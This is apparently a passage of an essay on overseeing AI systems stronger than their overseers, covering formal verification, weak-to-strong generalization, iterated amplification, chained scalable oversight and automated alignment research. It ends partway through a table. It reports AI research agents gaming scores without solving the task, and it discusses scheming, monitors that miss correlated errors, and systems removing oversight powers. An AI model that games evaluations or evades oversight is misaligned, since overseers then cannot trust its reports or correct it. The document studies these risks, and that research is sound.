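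AI systems can now help find such errors, but they are far from perfect. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 formal statements from real projects, of which 110 differed in meaning from the mathematics they were supposed to express. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% correctly, while calling every statement wrong would have scored 56%. The researchers searched project histories for likely errors, so the share of wrong statements isn't typical of Lean projects. Some reference labels may also be wrong, because an AI model proposed them and a person decided only the uncertain cases.

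Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is even harder than deciding whether programs halt. As with Turing's theorem, the limit is on what works in every case, so it doesn't stop people from judging most individual translations correctly or asking the writer what an ambiguous sentence means.

### Verified software

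Programmers can prove things about software in much the same way. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification requires. The project took about 20 person-years, including building tools, and produced some 200,000 lines of proof. At the same rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

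The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as crashes caused by the kernel code. But the original version depended on the compiler, the hardware and some 600 lines of low-level code working correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The proof also doesn't cover the applications that run on seL4, so a banking program could still send money to the wrong account. The most abstract version of the specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code.

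AI could greatly reduce the work of producing the proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language that finds many proofs automatically), 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Current models would probably do better, because these figures predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026. By 2 October 2026, one AI system had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems.

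The benchmark supplied the specifications, though. If producing proofs comes to require almost no effort, most of the remaining human work will be writing and reading specifications. An AI system can draft these too, but then people have to check whether it left anything out, as in the sorting example.

### Demanding proofs of safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI systems only with machine-checked proof that the software and hardware meet stated safety requirements. A superintelligence could do the difficult work of finding the proofs. People would need to trust only the requirements and the checker, because even a superintelligence can't prove something false.

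Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) develop a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model. The certificate may be probabilistic, for example showing that the chance of a violation is at most ε.

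Such a certificate is only as good as the world model. If δ is the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

the real chance of a violation is at most ε + δ.

Suppose a verifier proves that the risk is below one in a million, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model used in the proof leaves out something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it. A more capable AI system might increase that chance by acting in ways that nobody considered when building the model.

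Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, while the serious threats from AI are physical. He also argues that nobody has models or measurements good enough to prove what will happen in a human body or a society. For example, engineers could prove that the software in a hospital pump never requests more than 5 millilitres of a drug an hour, but a patient could still get an overdose if a valve stuck or a pharmacist filled the pump with the wrong concentration.

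Supporters can reply that engineers have always relied on imperfect models. Engineers design a bridge for more than the expected load, and they can also use a world model that allows for stuck valves and uncertainty about the patient. Sensors can detect when reality departs from the model and trigger a switch to a simpler, safer mode. This is a good reply for pumps, railways and power grids, where engineers know most of the ways things fail. It is weaker for an AI system that negotiates with people or does original research, because the ways such a system can fail are not as well known.

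Other critics think the bigger obstacle is specifying human aims precisely. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as harm, or weigh freedom against safety in a formula everyone accepts. If an AI system offered a proof that its economic plan was best for the public, the proof would have to rest on an assumption about what the public wants. People would have to judge that assumption, and they could get it wrong without noticing.

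In response, supporters of guaranteed safety say that a specification needn't capture everything people value. It can forbid a few outcomes that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as two trains on the same stretch of track. That makes the task much easier but weakens the guarantee, because a railway whose trains never collide could still be badly run. Calling such a system "provably safe" would be misleading without a list of the properties proved.

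### Truths without short proofs

Even with a perfect specification, an overseer who accepts only proved claims must reject some true ones. An example is the sentence "This sentence has no proof of fewer than 10^100 steps", where "proof" means a proof in a particular formal system. If the system had a proof that short, the sentence would be false, so if the system proves only truths, the sentence is true. The system can prove it by checking every shorter candidate proof, but the resulting proof has at least 10^100 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

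The argument above is short because it assumes that the system proves only truths. Kurt Gödel, who pioneered this kind of sentence, pointed out in 1936 that a stronger system can make some proofs enormously shorter. A far more capable AI system might therefore propose new axioms because they make important results provable in a few pages. People would have to decide whether to accept those axioms without help from the kernel.

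Proving things about large neural networks is also difficult in practice. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so 100 units can have up to 2^100 patterns of activity. Researchers can avoid checking most of these patterns in small networks, but nobody can prove general safety properties of a language model with billions of weights. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. What some networks have learned may be too complicated to rewrite this way.

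Developers could instead leave the network itself unproved and add a gatekeeper, a small program that checks the network's actions. The network would have to supply a proof that each action it proposed was safe, and the gatekeeper would block any action without a valid proof. The gatekeeper would work the same way however capable the network became. But it would also block safe actions whose proofs were too long to find or depended on facts missing from the world model. For instance, a pump with a proved limit of 5 millilitres an hour would not deliver 6 to an unusual patient who needed it. The hospital would have to decide in advance whether a doctor could override the limit.

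## Retraining a strong system with weaker supervision

A gatekeeper can block a system's harmful actions, but the system will keep proposing them until someone retrains it. Retraining requires labels, which are the answers or ratings that a system learns from. If the system is more capable than its overseers, some of their labels will be worse than the answers it could have given, and training on them might lower its performance to theirs.

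Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a way to study this problem before superhuman systems exist. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

### How much of the gap training recovers

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples.
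2. Train a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

If the large model simply copied its supervisor, both would get the same score. In almost every case the large model did better, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure its extent by the performance gap recovered:

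(score after training on weak labels − supervisor's score) / (score after training on correct answers − supervisor's score).

Suppose the supervisor scores 60, the large model scores 72 after training on its labels, and the ceiling is 80. The large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A result of 0 means it matched its supervisor, and a negative result means it did worse.

Recovery is a share, so it can stay the same while the loss grows. If the ceiling were 100 instead of 80, a recovery of 0.6 would give a score of 84, 16 points short of the ceiling instead of 8. Calculating recovery also requires correct answers, so overseers couldn't measure it on tasks that only the system can do.

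The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. Recovery depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, it was above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest models.
- On chess puzzles, it could exceed 40% across small gaps but was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.
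- On predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, it was usually about 10%.

The last result is the most worrying for oversight, because reward models do exactly this task.

The capability gap can widen because the supervisor is weaker or because the system is stronger. For human overseers, it widens mostly because systems get stronger, since human ability changes slowly. When Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and used a larger student model, recovery rose on the language questions but fell on the chess puzzles.

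In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested two supervisors for the same strong model, Qwen-14B. One of the supervisors, GPT-2, is much weaker than the other.

| Test | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Qwen-14B after training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 46% |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 45% |
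| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 4% |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 18% |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 21% |
| | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 21% |

The better supervisor produced a model 9 to 15 points more accurate on every test, but the share of the gap recovered rose on only one of them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) also reports larger gains for a strong model with 7 billion weights when the supervisor was closer to it in size. In both cases, a smaller gap also meant better labels, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the gap from that of label quality.

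### Filtering out errors

One explanation of weak-to-strong generalization is that the strong model fails to copy its supervisor's random errors. Suppose a supervisor labels 25 very similar examples, and each label has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority label will be right about 98% of the time. A model that learns one rule for all 25 examples can therefore be far more accurate than the labels it learned from.

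Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. A student trained on enough of these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

A student can outperform its teacher without being the more capable model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a simple statistical model in which teacher and student have the same capacity and follow the same training rule. The student beats the teacher only if the number of labels lies within a certain range, because with too few it learns too little, and with too many it can reproduce the teacher's errors as well. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that adding labels eventually removed the student's advantage in language models.

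Training for too long can do the same kind of harm. On the language questions, Burns and colleagues could have raised recovery by 15 percentage points if they had stopped training at the best moment. But they needed correct answers to identify that moment, and Kenton and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained a model against a judge.

### Eliciting what the model already knows

The other leading explanation is that the labels elicit knowledge the strong model already has from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show the model that it should report this, which takes less skill than teaching it to program.

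Burns and colleagues found signs of this inside the models. Training a model on weak labels, despite their flaws, made the correct answer easier to read from its activations. Before this training, a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to the correct answers, classified 72% of test questions correctly. One fitted in the same way after the training classified 78% correctly.

If this explanation is right, a model with little pretraining should gain little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, all from different stages of pretraining. They used a much smaller model's labels to train each version to judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions did poorly. Later ones outperformed their supervisor, and then the improvement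 levelled off.

One of these tests measured how well a weighted sum of each version's activations identified the relevant concept. This measure predicted about 90% of the variation in the versions' later success. Some correlation was expected because both improve during pretraining, but the measure was a better predictor than the model's general ability to predict text.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show mathematically how pretraining could help in a small network. They represent the concept the network must learn as a direction in a space of *d* dimensions, and assume that pretraining has narrowed it down to a smaller space of *s* dimensions. The number of weak labels needed then grows roughly as *s*^1.5. With *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a learner without pretraining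 would need at least about 10,000. However, they guarantee accuracy only up to a level that depends partly on the supervisor's error.

### What each explanation predicts for a wider gap

Both explanations can be true, but they give different reasons for hope or concern as systems improve. If filtering out errors produces the gains, the size of those gains depends on how random the supervisor's mistakes look to the student. A more capable student might find patterns in mistakes that looked random to a weaker one, and copy them. So far the evidence points the other way, since larger models in Burns and colleagues' experiments copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

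If the gains come from elicitation, a stronger system should need little more than a hint, provided that pretraining taught it the relevant concept. The results on language questions fit this prediction well, but the chess results fit it badly. Larger models could learn to play better from correct answers, yet they recovered less of the gap from weak labels. The elicitation account could still hold if chess knowledge is harder to elicit, but supporting that explanation would require measuring how hard a concept is to elicit before training on weak labels. Yao and colleagues' test of the activations is a promising candidate for that measure.

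Under both explanations, the success of retraining depends on what the system learned in pretraining and on the kind of mistakes its supervisors make. Neither suggests that retraining becomes impossible at some fixed gap in ability.

### Errors that are easy to copy

Human raters make many systematic mistakes. Suppose they label 100 statements as true or false and get 90 right. A system that always reports the truth will match 90 of their labels, while one that predicts what the raters would say can match all 100. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours predicting the raters' labels over reporting the truth, unless the truth is easier for the system to learn.

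Burns and colleagues see an important difference between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman systems. Their large models had no special practice at imitating small ones, but a system pretrained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting people.

To see how much this might matter, they added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The test is extreme, because a real system would have to infer what its raters think. But it shows that weak-to-strong generalization can almost disappear even when the labels' accuracy and the capability gap stay the same.

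Collecting more labels does not solve the problem. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose judgments the student could reproduce exactly. The student removed most of the effect of these errors, but its accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's accuracy before the errors were added.

Yao and colleagues' theory gives a reason for this. Their upper bound on the student's final error includes the term

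2φ²/μ²,

where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training on correct answers would pull the student towards the truth. Doubling the bias quadruples this term, and further training doesn't remove it.

Some systematic errors come from spurious correlations, patterns that usually accompany the right answer but don't determine it, like the choice of scanner in the head-scan example. Similarly, a model trained mostly on images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts may mislabel a cow in a desert.

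Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed what happens when such a model supervises a stronger one. In their theory, the result depends on how the share of unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, compares between the examples the supervisor learned from and the new examples it labels. If the shares are equal, the strong model always outperforms its supervisor, given enough labels. If they differ, it can fail to, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows. Experiments with image models supported the theory.

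Human overseers of a far more capable system could easily be in this position. An engineer learns from ordinary bridges that slender supports are usually weak. If an AI system designs thousands of bridges from new materials, slender supports may be safe in most of them, but the engineer's ratings would still teach the system to avoid them.

### Letting the strong model disagree

One way to reduce copying is to let the strong model's own opinion count during training. For a yes-or-no question, let *w* be the supervisor's probability of "yes", and let *s* be 1 if the strong model itself favours "yes" and 0 if it favours "no". Burns and colleagues train the model towards

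(1 − α)*w* + α*s*,

where α is usually 0.5. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the strong model favours "yes", the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%. The model can therefore keep an answer that its supervisor thinks is wrong.

This raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap on the language questions. However, in Lang and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 as supervisor, it improved results on science questions but left Qwen-14B less accurate than GPT-2 on BoolQ.

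Lang and colleagues propose using the strong model's own answer when it is probably correct, and an adjusted version of the supervisor's label otherwise. They train the strong model to estimate whether its answer is correct, using other questions with known answers. With GPT-2 as supervisor, recovery on science questions rose from 46% to 65%. Liu and colleagues address spurious correlations similarly, by retraining the strong model on the examples where it is most confident.

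These methods are useful when the strong model disagrees because it knows more than its supervisor. If the model confidently holds a mistaken view that the supervisor is trying to correct, the methods make the correction less effective. An overseer who can't judge the answer herself will have trouble telling which is happening. The more weight she gives to the system's opinion, the less the training reflects her own.

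A weaker supervisor might do better to compare answers than to write them. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which had already learned to follow instructions, averaged 35.2 on two tests of that skill. After it was trained on answers from a 3-billion-weight model that scored 22.8, its score fell to 23.4, barely above its supervisor's. The paper's method compares the small model before and after it learned from preferences, and generates answers by favouring words that this learning made more probable. Training the strong model on these answers, and then on comparisons between them and its own answers, raised its score to 52.7.

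The small model was a poor example to follow, but the way it changed still indicated which answers were better. People's comparisons of answers may likewise be more useful for training than the answers they write themselves, provided that they tend to prefer the better answer, which they may not do on the hardest questions.

### Knowledge that people never wrote down

Language models were trained on many human answers to questions like those in the experiments, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit. A superhuman system might have learned, for example through trial and error, something that no person has written down.

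Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models that had learned from pictures without any labels. An older program, AlexNet, identified objects correctly 56.6% of the time. The better of two stronger models reached 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct labels, so AlexNet's labels were enough to recover about 42% of the gap. Elicitation therefore doesn't require the model to have seen labelled answers before. But people recognise everyday objects very well, so the test gives little evidence about concepts that people lack.

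Overseers could avoid some bad labels by rating only the cases they understand and hoping that the system applies what it learns to harder ones. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles and then tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well as they had without the training, or slightly worse. Large models often did well in a similar test on language questions, so good labels on easy cases are sometimes enough.

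All these methods depend on the system not working against its training, which is a separate question from whether the labels are good enough. Burns and colleagues propose retraining a moderately superhuman system that could then help with alignment research, so their plan doesn't require people to supervise across an unlimited gap. They suggest, as an example, that the system might have at most 10,000 times the effective computing power of its supervisor. In chess, recovery across wide gaps improved when models of intermediate size passed the supervision along in smaller steps.

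## Oversight passed from one generation of AI to the next

Several plans for overseeing very capable AI systems would pass supervision along in small steps, as Burns and colleagues did with their chess models. People would supervise a system only slightly more capable than themselves. That system would then help them supervise a slightly more capable one, and so on. This would replace one enormous capability gap with many small ones.

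### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method from which these plans descend, iterated amplification. It repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Several copies of the current AI system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
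4. The system trains to give that answer by itself, and the person starts again with copies of the improved system.

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. It can't wait ten years to see which works better, and the designs may be too complicated for one expert to judge alone. The expert could ask copies of an AI system to estimate the costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, then weigh their answers herself. Christiano and colleagues expect such a team to be "modestly smarter" than a single copy. The next version of the system learns to match the team, and the expert working with copies of that version should do better again.

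The method works only if a person can coordinate several copies of the AI well enough to outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues think that's realistic, because human organisations often outperform individuals and the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do even 10% better than one, the system has something to learn. But the method may fail on problems like the one Bostrom described, where the parts all depend on one another.

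Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing puzzles. In one, the system learned a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and had to say where an item would be after dozens of shuffles. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the system can find where it is after 16, then where 16 more would take it. The system learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. However, a short program, not a person, split the questions and combined the answers. The experiments therefore don't show whether people can split real problems this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

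### From copies to generations

Later plans apply the same reasoning to successive generations of AI systems. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a design in which a person working with the previous version of a model inspects each new version. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which AI systems also do much of the research on how to make their successors safe.

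In that plan, people first establish that an initial system, Agent 0, isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Copies of Agent 0 and human researchers then study how to train Agent 1 safely and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2. The hope is that Agent N can do whatever research Agent N+1 requires, as long as the gap between them stays small.

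### How often one system can oversee a stronger one

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call such a chain nested scalable oversight and try to estimate how often it would succeed. They had language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight, then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

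They expected a model's rating in a game to depend on its general rating in three stages. A model with too little general ability can't play, so its game rating stays at a floor. Above some threshold, its game rating rises linearly with its general rating. Once the model plays perfectly, its game rating stops rising. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy.

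Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight to estimate how often a chain would succeed if the final system's general rating was 400 points above the first overseer's. At that gap, Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose game rating rose faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
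| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program has a hidden fault | The opponent's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional AI system in a simulation | The overseer's | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would win half of the debates, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. These results also use the best number of steps for each game, and success generally fell further as the gap widened.

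The percentages are rough. The tested models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues add that they told the models to act as opponents instead of training them to, and that the games are much simpler than real oversight. They also note that the steps in a real chain of oversight may not be independent of one another. A system trained to defeat oversight might be harder to catch, but a real overseer would probably have better tools than the models had.

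The differences between the games are more informative than the percentages. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight where this is true, and for ones that favour the overseer when both sides are equally capable.

### How many steps to use

Splitting a gap into more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed. In the simplest version of Engels and colleagues' model, both sides' game ratings rise point for point with their general ratings. If the total gap is Δ and the overseer has an advantage of *A* points over an equally capable opponent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

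P(*n*) = (1 + 10^((Δ/*n* − *A*)/400))^(−*n*).

With a total gap of 800 points and an advantage of 400, this gives:

| Number of steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, making success almost four times as likely as a single step does, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues prove that if the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, splitting the gap doesn't help, because each extra step lowers the chance of success more than the smaller gaps raise it.

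### A chain that never ends

Engels and colleagues calculate results for chains of up to 20 steps towards a fixed target. Their equations also imply what would happen in an endless chain where each generation is stronger than the last by the same amount, although the researchers don't analyse that case.

Let *L* be the overseer's lead in game rating at the first step, and let *c* be the amount by which this lead grows with each generation. The chance of failure at step *j*, counting from zero, is then

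*f*_j = 1 / (1 + 10^((*L* + *cj*)/400)).

The chance that the chain has never failed is the product of all the factors 1 − *f*_j. This product stays above zero only if the failure chances add up to a finite number, so there are three cases:

- If the overseer's rating rises faster than its opponent's, *c* is positive and the failure chances shrink by a roughly constant factor. Their sum is finite, and total success tends to a positive limit.
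- If both ratings rise equally fast, *c* is zero. Every step has the same chance of failure, and total success tends to zero.
- If the overseer's rating rises more slowly, *c* is negative. Each step is riskier than the last, and total success tends to zero even faster.

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the chain has a 60% chance of completing 10 steps without a failure and an 8% chance of completing 50. If the chance of failure starts at 5% but halves with every step, the chain has about a 90% chance of never failing. For this to happen, the overseer's lead must start at about 510 points and grow by roughly 120 with each generation. If the chance of failure falls by only a tenth with each step, the chain's chance of never failing drops to about 60%.

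Three of the four games are in the favourable case, if the fitted trends continue. But a positive limit can still be very low, because it can't exceed the chance of success at the first step. The favourable case also can't last for ever if the oversight task has a maximum level of performance, because once both sides reach it, the overseer's lead stops growing and each new generation carries the same risk as the one before.

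In practice, the size of the constant risk of failure at each step matters more than what happens after infinitely many steps. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, a chain would have a 99% chance of surviving 100 generations. If it were 5%, the chance of survival would fall below half after 14 generations.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested whether AI systems can do some of the research that such a chain requires. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels. Two of the human researchers had spent a week adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The copies recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

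Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. But one of the leading methods gave no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. Some copies had found ways to score well without solving the problem. The team detected and disqualified those attempts, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that human oversight "remains essential".

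In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known failings of AI models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each failing, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared the results. The methods could use only about half an hour of training on one chip, and they were not allowed to train the small model to copy a more capable one.

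Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance to a perfect score. They also worked on a test that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failings, and Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours Claude, because each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise a proposal after seeing how it performed, whereas Claude's result for each failing was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI systems search for methods, and people refine those methods.

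In most of these experiments, the researcher was much more capable than the model it was improving, whereas in a chain each model would have to improve a more capable one. In one experiment that came closer to this, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failings in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, and Opus 4.8 scored 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%.

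That is an encouraging result for a single, very small step. It doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could oversee a model trying to resist it. The early version had already received some safety training. Sonnet 5 also chose its best attempt using the same automated audit that produced the 65%, so that figure may be somewhat too high. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks.

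### Errors that later generations inherit

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failings that existing tests can measure, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the most important research tasks have no such test. One example is judging how much a laboratory experiment reveals about a future system's behaviour. If human judgment on such questions is systematically wrong, AI systems that learn from it will be wrong too, even if they are not deceptive.

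Small errors can add up quickly when each answer depends on earlier ones. Suppose a system that learns through iterated amplification gets 1% of the simplest questions wrong, and each harder answer combines two easier ones. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 2% of answers are wrong at the next level and about 47% after six levels. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell only slightly at each level. A more capable successor may filter out some of its teacher's random errors, as in weak-to-strong generalization, but it is more likely to learn the systematic ones.

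If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will be those that people tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these mistakes to be unlike any that a human researcher would make. An AI system might also invent a flawed measure of safety, and every later system that relies on the measure would inherit the flaw.

Scientists have corrected many widely shared mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers can't rely on a similar correction in AI safety, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for systems that could do irreversible harm. With weaker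 generations, developers may still discover such mistakes while the harm is tolerable, if the mistakes have visible effects before the systems become dangerous.

A chain that stops because nobody can find a safe way to train the next system is much less worrying. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developers would at least know they had failed.

### Shared blind spots

An overseer may miss exactly the errors its successor makes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and by older Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, the overseers in a chain could become less independent as they become more capable.

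If a radiologist and a program each misread 10% of scans and their errors were unrelated, both would misread the same scan only 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, that would rise to about 8%, so a radiologist overseeing the program would miss most of its errors. Chen and colleagues' main experiments had a similar weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), but that count leaves out any cheating the model couldn't recognise or tended to excuse.

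Shared assumptions cause similar problems when people combine evidence. Suppose ten studies conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues add that a new ability in the next system could make such an assumption false without warning.

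A chain of oversight can be more reliable when its steps tend to fail together. If ten steps each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If the steps can fail only because of a single shared flaw, which has a 5% chance of occurring, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Assuming independence, as Engels and colleagues do, could therefore underestimate the chain's reliability. Shared blind spots are harmful mainly because they make each step less reliable than it appears.

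### Sudden jumps in capability

Developers can't choose the exact size of each step, because they learn how capable a new system is only after training it. In the example with a 400-point advantage, the overseer has a 76% chance of succeeding against a system 200 points stronger, but only 24% if the gap turns out to be 600. A gap that looks modest overall can also include a large jump in one dangerous skill.

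A developer who discovers a jump in capability between generations could train systems of intermediate ability before going further, or use earlier versions of the new system to fill the gap. Either would take time and money that a company in a close race might not want to spend.

The step from AI less capable than people to AI more capable than people may be the hardest to test in advance. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their safety methods only on the less capable systems, which often misbehave in ways that are easy to see. Success with many such systems doesn't show that the methods will work on the first system whose mistakes people can't recognise.

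### Whether people are still the overseers

People can gradually drop out of a chain of oversight. In iterated amplification, a person at first splits questions and combines answers, but Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate her so that she has to answer fewer questions herself. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to end up in a role like a funding body's, reviewing results and deciding where to spend money while AI systems do the research and increasingly write the safety assessments.

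*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that some researchers think iterated amplification could still keep systems aligned with human aims because every ability and behaviour of the final system would originate in human supervision. But human oversight also requires people who can evaluate and correct the system now, and they may be unable to do so even if its behaviour came from earlier human supervision.

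Keeping people involved would take a lot of work. Chen and colleagues required Claude to write a short paper explaining each method before seeing its results, so that a person could check what it had done. Reading all 1,601 papers at half an hour each would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on how to extend human oversight to this much AI output, and no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

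Shareholders also rely on a chain of directors, managers and auditors, whose jobs few shareholders could do. They can still compare the company's reports with its dividends and vote to replace the directors. People at the start of a long chain of AI overseers would need similar powers, including access to evidence from outside the chain. If an AI system designs a hospital's treatments, for example, people could count how many patients recover without asking another AI system whether the treatments were good.

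## Which powers of oversight last as the gap grows

Counting how many patients recover takes no medical skill, but it does take records that the AI system can't alter. These two points suggest a test for any power that overseers have. A power of oversight lasts as the capability gap grows if:

1. people can use it well without matching the system's ability; and
2. the system cannot, or will not, remove what the power depends on.

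A power becomes useless if it fails the first condition, even if the system is perfectly obedient. If it meets only that condition, it lasts until the system is both able and inclined to take it away.

### Seven powers

| Power | Ability people need to use it well | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a proof | Little, once they have a sound specification | A working checker |
| Refusing deployment | Little, if doubt is reason enough | Control over release, and a way to manage without the system |
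| Cutting off computing power | Little to do it, more to know when | Control of the data centres, and a way to manage without the system |
| Setting goals | Knowledge of what people want | A system that pursues the goals as people meant them |
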